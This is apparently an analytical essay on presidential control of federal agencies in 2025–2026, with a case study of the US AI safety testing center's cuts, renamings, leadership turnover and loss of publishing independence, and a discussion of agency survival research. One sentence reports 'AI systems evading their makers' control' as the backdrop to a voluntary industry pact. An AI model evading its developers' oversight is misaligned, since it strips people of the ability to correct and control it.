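Trump put part of the theory into Executive Order 14215 in February 2025. The order makes the president's and attorney general's opinions on questions of law binding on every executive branch employee. An official who believes an instruction is illegal may not present that view as the government's position unless the president or attorney general authorizes it.

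The administration also changed who holds federal jobs and on what terms. In 2020 Trump created Schedule F, a category for career employees who influence policy. President Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump restored it as Schedule Policy/Career on his first day back in office. Employees in this category keep their career posts but lose the right to notice and appeal before dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), official guidance extends the category to jobs that involve viewing or circulating unpublished policy proposals, which could include many people who make no policy decisions.

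Trump created Schedule G in July 2025 for additional political appointees who make or promote policy and normally leave with the president. In the delegation model, Schedule Policy/Career strengthens the threat of dismissal for existing officials, while Schedule G brings in new officials with different preferences.

The Senior Executive Service consists of about 10,000 managers who connect appointees with the rest of the workforce. By law, political appointees may fill no more than 10 percent of its positions. Trump could increase his influence without changing that limit. He reduced the number of posts reserved for career executives and had agencies rebuild the boards that select career members, with an appointee as chair. His administration later made adherence to presidential policy the most important part of performance reviews.

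About 200,000 federal workers left during the administration's first eight months, even as it expanded the immigration agencies. Some accepted offers to resign with pay, and others lost their jobs. Trump also removed leaders of the bodies that protect federal employees, including the Merit Systems Protection Board. Lewis notes that their removal made it harder for staff to contest their treatment. Whistleblowers under the new schedule must rely on their own agency for protection against retaliation, instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *OPM Finalizes Schedule Policy/Career Rule to Strengthen Accountability* (2026).

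### The courts and the rules in late 2026

Trump won the largest legal dispute, which was over whether a president can remove the heads of independent commissions without cause. In March 2025 he dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, the commission whose caseload Weingast and Moran had studied. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes the reason she was given, that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld that limit.

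On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the president alone holds the executive power, so he must be able to dismiss those who exercise it for him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. In a separate case that day, the Court upheld protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history. The rulings did not directly affect the US center, which already answered to a Commerce Secretary whom the president could dismiss.

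The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect lower officials from removal. The administration had been dismissing some career employees with letters that cited Article II as sufficient authority. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years and the daughter of a prominent opponent of Trump, received such a letter in July 2025. On 26 October 2026, Judge Furman held in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that her dismissal violated the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 (Furman, 2026). He relied on nearly two centuries of precedent that lets Congress restrict the removal of officers below the top rank, and rejected the argument that the Supreme Court's recent decisions had undone it.

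Judge Furman ruled Maurene Comey's firing unlawful, and the Justice Department plans to appeal (The Dispute Index, *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful*, 2026). Chuzi (2026), a lawyer for dismissed employees, argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that this ruling and another in favour of Mary Comans, a former FEMA official, matter to other career staff who received similar letters. On 4 December, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* that one more such case could proceed. Comey's victory took fifteen months, by which time she had another job. She won back pay, but her formal reinstatement ended when she started that job, so her old office did not get her back.

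Reclassification has a different legal basis, so the *Comey* ruling does not settle whether it is lawful. The 1978 act excludes certain policy-making posts from its protections, and the administration claims that Schedule Policy/Career merely applies this exclusion. Under OPM's final rule, which took effect on 9 March 2026, the president, not OPM, moves posts into the schedule. This may protect the decisions from lawsuits, because the Administrative Procedure Act allows people to challenge an agency's decisions as arbitrary, but not the president's.

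*Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (Hsu, 2026) reports on Trump's June order, which covered only about a sixth of the 50,000 posts the administration had once predicted. The order's scope is unclear because there is little public documentation of which jobs changed, according to *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (Wagner, 2026). Unions have challenged the policy in federal courts in Washington and Maryland. *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit* (Law360) reports that a separate dispute, over layoffs during the 2025 shutdown, has been settled in principle, subject to Justice Department approval.

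### Ordinary incentives or a break with them

Much of this looks like what Moe predicted in 1985. Voters blame the president for the whole government, and he has sought more appointees, more power to dismiss officials and more decisions for his own staff. Statecraft finds that tactics have changed very little since Nixon and that the new ideas are mostly legal.

But Moe expected presidents to work largely within the institutions they inherited. Lewis quotes his list of their methods: "manipulating civil service rules, proposing minor reorganizations, and pressing for modifying legislation". Schedule Policy/Career fits that list, but closing USAID without legislation and dismissing protected employees on the president's constitutional authority alone do not. Moe now sees greater danger. *Trajectory of Power* (2025), which he wrote with William Howell, describes the rise of a "strongman presidency",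 and Lewis counts it among the dire warnings about American democracy.

Lewis's 2026 article leaves open whether Trump is a new Andrew Jackson, breaking norms within ordinary politics, or a threat to the rule of law. It suggests how similar incentives could produce much more extreme conduct. Earlier presidents avoided actions that courts would probably overturn, because a defeat embarrassed them and angered legislators whose votes they needed. Trump benefits if he wins or if the case drags on until it no longer matters, and he can present a defeat to his supporters as proof that he is fighting a corrupt system. On this account, Moe's theory explains why a president wants control, but how far he goes to get it depends on how much doing so would hurt him politically.

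Biden gave up a tool of control when he revoked Schedule F, which seems to count against Moe. His decision is easier to explain if presidents mainly want control over agencies that disagree with them, as Lewis's appointment figures suggest, because a Democrat had less to fear from the staff whom Schedule F threatened. A harder test will come when a president of either party inherits both a workforce that Trump's appointees helped to select and the power to dismiss commissioners.

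### The democratic arguments

Supporters of presidential control point out that voters choose the president but not civil servants. If officials can frustrate the president's program, an election changes less than voters were led to expect, and voters cannot tell whom to blame. In 1937 the Brownlow Committee, which President Roosevelt had appointed to study government management, declared that "strong executive leadership is essential to democratic government today". The Office of Personnel Management (2026) defended its rule similarly, as a way to remove employees who obstruct the democratic process by deliberately subverting presidential directives. It also promised that agencies would keep filling the reclassified jobs on a nonpartisan basis.

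Opponents reply that voters elect Congress too. When a president refuses to carry out a statute, he overrides a decision that elected legislators made and that an earlier president usually signed. Job protections also have a democratic purpose. Before the Pendleton Act of 1883, federal employees got their jobs through party service and came and went with each administration. The act freed them from any obligation to contribute money or political work. Skye Perryman of Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes the new schedule, told Federal News Network that the schedule makes politically motivated firings and hirings possible (*Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026).

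There is also a practical objection, which applies whether or not presidents ought to have control. *Presidential influence and the administrative state*, a dissertation comparing four agencies under three presidents, argues that confrontation can reduce a president's influence by provoking Congress, the courts, interest groups and the agencies themselves. It recommends bargaining instead.

The *Slaughter* decision sharpened the conflict between Congress and the president. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them. He added that a president would probably veto any bill to take those powers back. The democratic case for presidential control is therefore weakest where Congress granted a power on the condition that the agency be independent and cannot easily withdraw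 it. The case is much stronger for a body like the US center, because an earlier administration created it and set its tasks.

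## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute from 2025 to 2026

When Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, the US center was fourteen months old and still called the AI Safety Institute. That day he rescinded President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a batch of Biden's orders at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas", according to The National (2026).

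The repeal did not abolish the center, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. The Commerce Department's decision to create it remained in effect until someone changed it.

### Cuts and a new task list in 2025

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving, before the institute had received new instructions. Laurie Locascio, the head of NIST, had stepped down about a month earlier. The administration also left the institute's staff out of the February AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation of AI.

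The government then dismissed probationary employees across its agencies. Axios' *Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported in February that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its roughly 3,400 employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. The institute looked especially vulnerable because it was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. Meyer wrote that the cuts might be fatal to it.

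In March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff, according to Axios. Dismissing probationary employees could have emptied the center, but these cuts left its testers in place, although the count does not include people who resigned. Axios gave no reason for the smaller number. Howard Lutnick, who had just become Commerce Secretary, may have influenced it. At his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he wanted light-touch American standards that the rest of the world would follow.

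Lutnick changed the center's name and tasks on 3 June 2025 by issuing a press statement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the center within NIST, made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and gave it six tasks:

- Write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
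- Sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. These were to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.
- Assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- Look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors.
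- Develop evaluation methods and carry out evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.
- Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

The last task concerns trade policy more than safety. The second is close to what a safety institute would do anyway, but the words "demonstrable" and "unclassified" narrow it. "Demonstrable" leaves less room to study dangers that no existing model has shown, such as a future system its makers cannot control. "Unclassified" mattered more a year later, when the administration decided who should run its secret tests.

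The AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations that the White House published in July 2025, also put the center in charge of evaluating advanced models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. It asked the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions or censor answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. Although the plan was not an executive order, Commerce later renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024 to reflect the plan and Lutnick's instructions, Axios reported in May 2026.

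The center continued testing AI models, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety to accelerating AI. By May 2026 it had published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely.

### Three heads between April and July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organizations because it could hack into computer systems. The company was already in a dispute with the administration. It had declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk to national security.

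That same month Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct the center. He was out within days, and accounts differ. According to the Washington Post, as summarized by the government technology news site MeriTalk, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, that Commerce chose somebody else while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

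The accounts disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job. Most later reports follow the Post and give him four days in office, though some may simply be repeating it. Both versions could be true, since a director in his first week may well still be onboarding. In either case, the decision relied on the power to appoint and remove a director without a Senate vote.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*). In its April announcement, as Mitchell quoted it, the department had called Fall the "next Director" and described the leadership he would bring, without mentioning a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of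 NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still lacked one on 8 November, according to ABC News.

### Executive Order 14409

Fall was still in charge when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order created a new process for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave the main roles to the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects classified networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks.

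The order gave these bodies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking what AI models can do in cyberspace, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold. Within the same 60 days, the bodies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

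The order the White House issued does not mention the center. It requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials. The center's task list covered only unclassified evaluations, so Trump could give the classified work to other agencies without formally taking anything away from the center. Still, the Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

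The center also had little influence on the administration's strongest action against a model that summer. In the second week of June, Anthropic publicly released Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Within days Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on the company, and Anthropic took both models offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime. The controls came less than two weeks after an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

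Commerce lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Mitchell's *SCOOP: Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026). But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger center, found that the center's evaluations seemed to have had little effect on the outcome. It attributed the decision to a contest for influence among business leaders, cabinet members and White House aides. Lutnick could impose the controls because Commerce has legal authority over exports, which the center lacks.

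### The halt to publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who works in the White House rather than at Commerce, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Officials could stop the reports with an instruction because no statute required the center to publish them.

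The halt was partial. On 17 July NIST released the center's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and on 23 July it published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with the UK institute. Both models are Chinese. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research", but that doesn't fit the first weeks after the instruction.

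In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, made a narrower complaint in a letter to Lutnick. He objected that the center had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had specifically requested. Both July releases concerned Chinese models, so officials may have meant the pause mainly for American ones, but that is a guess without the wording of the instruction.

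### Control moves toward the White House

Cairncross's authority over the center seems to have come from Lutnick. Reuters, relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, wrote that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and another White House official, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the center six months earlier. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. That would put the invitation in about April, the month of Burns's removal and well before the executive order.

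This account came from an unnamed senior Commerce official, who had reason to present the arrangement as the department's own idea. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) offers some support for it. Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios to ask that the center resume publication, and only copied Lutnick. If the account is right, this was centralization in Moe's sense, but a department head began it voluntarily, whereas Nixon's secretaries united against the president's staff.

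The autumn renaming followed from Trump's September order on terminology, which applied to every agency, so the new name is not evidence of a decision about this agency in particular.

In October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*). He named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI czar, which put one more senior official with an interest in the center's work above it.

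The Information also reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. By early November the administration had asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press.

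Neither account shows that the three have formally left NIST. Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

### What changed and what continued

| Feature | January 2025 | Late 2026 | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | CAISSI, after two changes | Lutnick's statement; Trump's order on terminology |
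| Stated purpose | Safe and trustworthy AI | Security, innovation and American standards | Lutnick's statement; AI Action Plan |
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly | Head of NIST, as acting director | Departures, and one removal |
| Control | NIST and Commerce | NIST and Commerce, with two White House officials | Lutnick's reported invitation; request to staff |
| Reports on models | Published | Paused in June 2026, with at least two exceptions | Instruction from administration officials |
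| Model testing | Yes | Yes, alongside a classified process under other agencies | Executive Order 14409 |
| Company agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those two, Google, Microsoft and xAI | Renegotiation and new agreements |
| Home | NIST | NIST | None |

Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing advanced models and doing research, as it had since the Biden administration. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined under Biden, was still its head of AI safety. In May, Commerce removed the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. The removal does not by itself cancel the agreements, but it makes their terms harder for outsiders to check.

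The center's funding rose to about $15 million for 2026. Congress provided its yearly $10 million, and a federal technology fund added a $10 million loan spread over two years. This is probably why Transformer put the UK institute's funding at almost six times the center's, rather than eight times.

It is less clear how much the continued testing achieves. Transformer looked at the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with their new models in 2026. Those documents listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from the US center. The center may have found fewer, since it has less than a third of the UK institute's staff, or the companies may not have published what it found.

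Most of the documented changes concern who can give the center instructions and who can read its results. There is much less evidence about whether its staff now see the purpose of their work differently, which would be a change of mission in Wilson's sense.

### More testing under the same president

Theories about new principals explain the events of 2025 fairly well. A president with different aims took office, cancelled his predecessor's order, and had a new Commerce Secretary rewrite the center's tasks within five months. But in 2026, policy moved partway back under the same president. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Executive Order 14409 resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had rescinded on his first day. Axios called the testing agreements of May 2026 a "sharp change" from an approach that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

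The reversal was smaller than it looks, because the 2025 task list already included tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Trump had not ordered the center to stop testing. He also continued to rely on the companies, asking the leading developers in September 2026 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact after reports of AI systems evading their makers' control. But a 30-day pre-release government review and export controls that took two models offline both went well beyond anything in the 2025 statement.

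Better hacking abilities are the most obvious cause, and the timing fits. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, reports appeared in early May that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, and Trump signed the order on 2 June. The order's content fits too, since its benchmarks measure cyber capabilities and its other sections deal mainly with defending networks and prosecuting hackers. If Trump had come to share Biden's wider concerns, he would probably have included more. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's opposition to regulation with its recognition of the new risks. One would expect such an order from a principal whose goals stayed much the same while circumstances changed.

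The people around the president had also changed. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were technology investors who had shaped the administration's AI agenda. Sacks had left for an advisory council earlier in the year, and Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns, though she had not usually dealt with AI policy.

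If "the principal" means everyone who decides in the president's name, its membership changed without an election, which would be coalitional drift inside a single administration. This drift is hard to separate from the effect of the new models, because Mythos gave Bessent his reason to get involved. The change of personnel was also incomplete, since Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued to argue for Sacks's more industry-friendly approach.

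Neither explanation accounts for why an administration that wanted more testing did not give its existing testers more authority. The NSA was an obvious choice for classified work, and the center was very small. Burns's removal suggests that the White House also distrusted people with ties to Anthropic, where many of the field's experts have worked. Rivalry between officials probably mattered too. The Journal called the June order a win for Bessent and Cairncross, and Axios reported nine days later that the two were in conflict over how involved the Treasury should be. If a single principal had wanted more testing, we would expect a stronger center. The center's gaining more supervisors but no new powers is less surprising with several principals competing to direct the testing.

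## Why older agencies with strong cultures may be harder to redirect

The US center was nineteen months old when Howard Lutnick rewrote its tasks with a press statement. Leaders who take over much older agencies often issue instructions and see little change. Decades of shared training and routine can give staff a settled view of their work, which they keep when the leadership changes. An older agency has also survived its early years, when it had few allies, unfinished procedures and staff who were easy to dismiss. Both explanations fit the US center, but they don't account very well for the federal staff cuts of 2025.

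### How staff come to act alike without orders

In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the sociologist Philip Selznick distinguished organizations from institutions. An organization is a tool that its owners can replace with a better one. It becomes an institution when people infuse it with value "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". Its members then care about the organization itself and its way of working, and they resist changes that would be sensible for a mere tool. Selznick thought good leaders build this commitment on purpose, because it makes an organization unusually good at something.

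Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) describes how one agency did this. The US Forest Service employed nearly 800 district rangers, who worked far from Washington among ranchers and loggers wanting favors. Kaufman studied five districts and found that the rangers mostly did what headquarters wanted. This was partly due to ordinary supervision. A thick manual settled many decisions in advance, and inspectors compared rangers' daily diaries with the work on the ground.

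The Forest Service also shaped what rangers wanted to do. It hired graduates of forestry schools, who already shared similar ideas about good forest management. It moved young rangers from district to district so that they grew attached to the Service rather than to their neighbors, and it filled senior posts from within. As a result, a ranger could make the decision headquarters would have made and see it as his own professional judgment.

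This kind of conformity helps leaders who share the agency's outlook and hinders those who don't. On the 0-to-10 scale used earlier, suppose an agency's staff prefer policy at 7.5, and a new director replaces a fifth of them with people who prefer 4. The average preference falls to 6.8. If a strong culture then shifts the newcomers' preference to 7, the average rises to 7.4. These numbers are invented, but they show why a director might have to keep replacing people for years, or replace most of them at once.

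Culture also affects how energetically staff carry out instructions. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* that employees give less effort and fewer resources to tasks outside their culture, and that agencies resist new tasks that seem incompatible with it. American diplomats, for instance, valued contact with the people of their host country and gave embassy security a low priority. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because undercover work with drug money might corrupt his agents. Staff in such an agency can resist an unwelcome task without disobeying, by assigning it to junior people or leaving it until the familiar work is finished.

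These accounts explain how staff come to agree better than they explain how long that agreement holds against a determined new president. They also don't show that an agency must be old to have a strong culture. The EPA was only about ten years old when Reagan took office, yet Wood found that its clean-air enforcement could move in the opposite direction from what its new superiors wanted. The agency had recruited many people who believed in its purpose, which may have strengthened its culture as much as decades of routine would have.

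Older agencies may also resist change for reasons that have little to do with values. Kling's *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations* summarizes the economist's argument about promotion. A fast-growing agency attracts and keeps ambitious people, whom Downs called "climbers". When growth slows, many leave, and "conservers", who mainly want to keep what they have, come to dominate. A conserver may resist a new mission without caring about the old one. New leaders could probably win conservers over by protecting their jobs, which would not work on a committed forester.

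### Why newness makes an agency vulnerable

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the term "liability of newness" for the tendency of young organizations to fail more often than old ones. New organizations, he wrote in a passage quoted in Hudson's *Liability of Newness*, "generally involve new roles, which have to be learned". People in an old organization can learn a job from whoever did it before, but people in a new one have to work out who does what while depending on colleagues they hardly know and outsiders who aren't used to dealing with them. Stinchcombe thought the problem was worst for new types of organization, and a government office for testing advanced AI models was a new type in 2023.

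According to Talking About Organizations' *Social Structure & Organizations*, Stinchcombe also held that organizations take on a form from the circumstances of their founding and often keep it despite efforts to change them. So although young organizations are fragile, those that survive may be hard to change. He did not say how long the form takes to set, so his theory does not predict whether a new president who arrives fourteen months after an agency's founding can still reshape it.

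Downs (1967), in *Inside Bureaucracy*, applied a similar idea to government. He argued that a new bureau must pass an initial survival threshold by becoming large enough to provide useful services and old enough to have regular dealings with the people who use them. Before that, few outsiders would lose anything if it disappeared.

Young agencies also have a more practical weakness, because American employment law gives new federal employees less protection from dismissal. A new employee in the competitive service, which covers most ordinary federal posts, normally serves one year of probation. In the excepted service, which agencies use for many specialist jobs, most people without veterans' preference wait two years for full appeal rights. Until then a manager can dismiss them with little process, and in early 2025 they could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as discrimination over party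 politics or marital status. Trump tightened the rule in April 2025 with Executive Order 14284, under which a probationary employee's job ends when probation does unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest.

The rule applies to individual employees, but it affects new offices most. An agency of 1,000 that replaces 8 percent of its staff each year has about 80 people in their first year. An office that opened fourteen months ago has nobody with two years' service, apart from people who transferred from other government jobs. Nover applied this reasoning to the US center in *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI* in February 2025, though NIST's dismissals the following month spared its technical staff.

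Across the government, far fewer probationary employees lost their jobs permanently than the first reports suggested. Wolfe (2025) wrote that agencies had started laying off some 220,000 of them. Baehler's *Safeguarding the US Federal Government Workforce* cites figures from the government's personnel office that show 7,000 probationary terminations for the whole year. That count probably leaves out people who got their jobs back, because the Treasury's inspector general reported that the Internal Revenue Service alone had improperly dismissed 7,300. By the same personnel office figures, only 24,000 of the year's 322,000 departures were involuntary. Most people therefore left in other ways, often under pressure to resign, and long service did not protect them from that pressure.

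### What the survival studies measured

The main statistical evidence on age comes from studies of which agencies survive. They use the hazard rate, which is the probability that an agency will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies, with these invented results:

| Year of life | Agencies at the start of the year | Abolished that year | Hazard rate |
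|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Fifth | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| Twentieth | 40 | 2 | 5.0% |

The government abolishes two agencies in the first year and two in the twentieth. Fewer agencies remain by the twentieth year, so an agency is two and a half times as likely to be abolished then as in the first.

Kaufman began this research with *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976), which found that only 27 of the 175 agencies inside executive departments in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that this method favors durable agencies because it misses any created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, which may be less secure.

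Lewis followed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, it had abolished 251 of them. *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly correctly gives this as 59 percent, while Lewis's article prints 62. An agency's average risk of being abolished was a little under 4 percent a year. The risk was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created, which would raise 4 percent to nearly 7. It was highest when one party had created the agency while controlling both Congress and the White House, and the other party then won both.

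Lewis did not settle how an agency's risk of termination changes with age. Downs wrote that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die", which implies that the risk is highest at birth. Theories of agency design imply that the risk rises with age, because founders protect a new agency well and their coalition later breaks up. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) proposed a third pattern. In their model, a politician who creates an agency cannot tell at first whether it will prove disobedient or incompetent. She knows how much trouble an average agency causes, and she learns about this one from rare events such as scandals.

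Closing an agency is costly and almost impossible to undo. A leader therefore waits until the agency causes so much more trouble than average that the excess outweighs both the cost of closure and the value of waiting to learn more. Hardly any agency causes that much trouble in its first months, so the risk of closure starts near zero. It rises as evidence builds up against the worst agencies, then falls once most of them have been closed. Research on businesses has a similar idea, the "liability of adolescence", which *Age dependence* (Sekiguchi, 2007) lists beside the liabilities of newness and obsolescence.

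Carpenter and Lewis tested the model on 398 of the agencies, 227 of which the government had abolished. The risk of abolition rose and then fell, as the model predicted, but the timing of the peak depends on the method. The peak is at about five years in a simple graph and between five and twelve in two other models. Carpenter and Lewis conclude that twelve is the best estimate. When they estimated each year separately, the risk in the early years was highest in the second and fifth, with no meaningful difference between the two. The US center was in its second year when Trump returned to office.

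The evidence for the early rise is weaker than the evidence against a steady increase. The estimated odds of abolition in the second year are about twice those in the first, but chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the first and fifth years about one time in ten. The later decline is clearer, since the risk of abolition is significantly lower in several years between the ninth and the sixteenth than in the fifth. The estimates for the eighteenth and nineteenth years return to the earlier peak, but they are imprecise because few agencies lived that long. Age seems to give some protection, but it is uneven and takes years to build up.

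None of this directly measures redirection. Both studies count an agency as surviving if it only changes its name or moves whole into another department. The US center would therefore count as surviving both of its renamings, if it entered the data, since Lewis excluded research bodies and offices too small to appear in the government's official manual. He acknowledged that the share of agencies abolished might be higher if he had counted agencies as abolished when their missions changed beyond recognition.

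Whether an agency has ended can look different under other definitions. Libgober (2020) asks if an agency has ended when its former staff do the same work under a new legal body. Kaufman's looser approach finds more continuity in such cases than Carpenter and Lewis's stricter one. *Organizational Demography* goes further and treats even a new name as a significant act of political control, and by that standard the US center has ended twice. The paper's example is the Dutch government's Air Traffic Security, which from 1998 was called Air Traffic Control the Netherlands to signal a more international approach.

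Long survival could even be a sign of weakness, because some old agencies may have lasted by doing what each administration asked. New leaders have little reason to abolish an agency that complies, whereas one that defies them risks closure. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) raises the opposite possibility. If the agencies that Congress shields from the president also last longest, the survivors will become harder to direct as a group, even if no single agency becomes more resistant with age. Survival data cannot be used to distinguish between these possibilities, because they record when an agency ended but not how often it changed course.

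### Political dislike and the cuts of 2025

If age or a strong culture protected agencies well, the oldest agencies should have fared best in 2025. Baehler reports staff losses for several of them. The founding dates here are general knowledge.

| Body | Founded | Change in staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| USAID | 1961 | −92% |
| Minority Business Development Agency | 1969 | −51% |
| Council on Environmental Quality | 1970 | −51% |
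| Federal Student Aid Office | 1998, in its present form | −46% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 1930, as the Veterans Administration | −6% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 2002 | −1% |

Baehler chose these agencies to contrast those the administration disliked with those it favored, so they are not a fair sample. They do show that age alone did not protect an agency from losing staff. Homeland Security is the youngest and lost the smallest share, while USAID had existed for 64 years and lost nearly everyone. The Minority Business Development Agency is part of the Commerce Department, like the US center. It lost half its staff even though it is authorized by statute, which the center is not.

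USAID also shows that a strong culture can't always protect an agency, because experienced staff can slow down an order only while they still have jobs. A president who expects resistance and doesn't need the work to continue can dismiss them all.

In February 2025, Stanford political scientist Adam Bonica tested whether agencies' perceived ideology predicted layoffs by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative associated with Elon Musk. He used a 2014 survey in which more than 1,500 federal executives rated agencies as liberal or conservative. Moynihan's *Trump and Musk are building a new spoils system* quotes his conclusion that ideology was "by far the strongest predictor".

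Policy Analysis Lab's *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* repeats the calculation with slightly newer data on 118 agencies. Among agencies with the same staff and budget, each point toward the conservative end of a scale from −2 (liberal) to +2 (conservative) lowered the probability of layoffs by 21 percentage points. Staff numbers made no clear difference. A budget ten times as large raised the probability by about 13 points, which counts against the idea that size protects an agency. Ideology, staff and budget together account for only about a quarter of the variation, so the model leaves out much of what determined whether an agency had layoffs.

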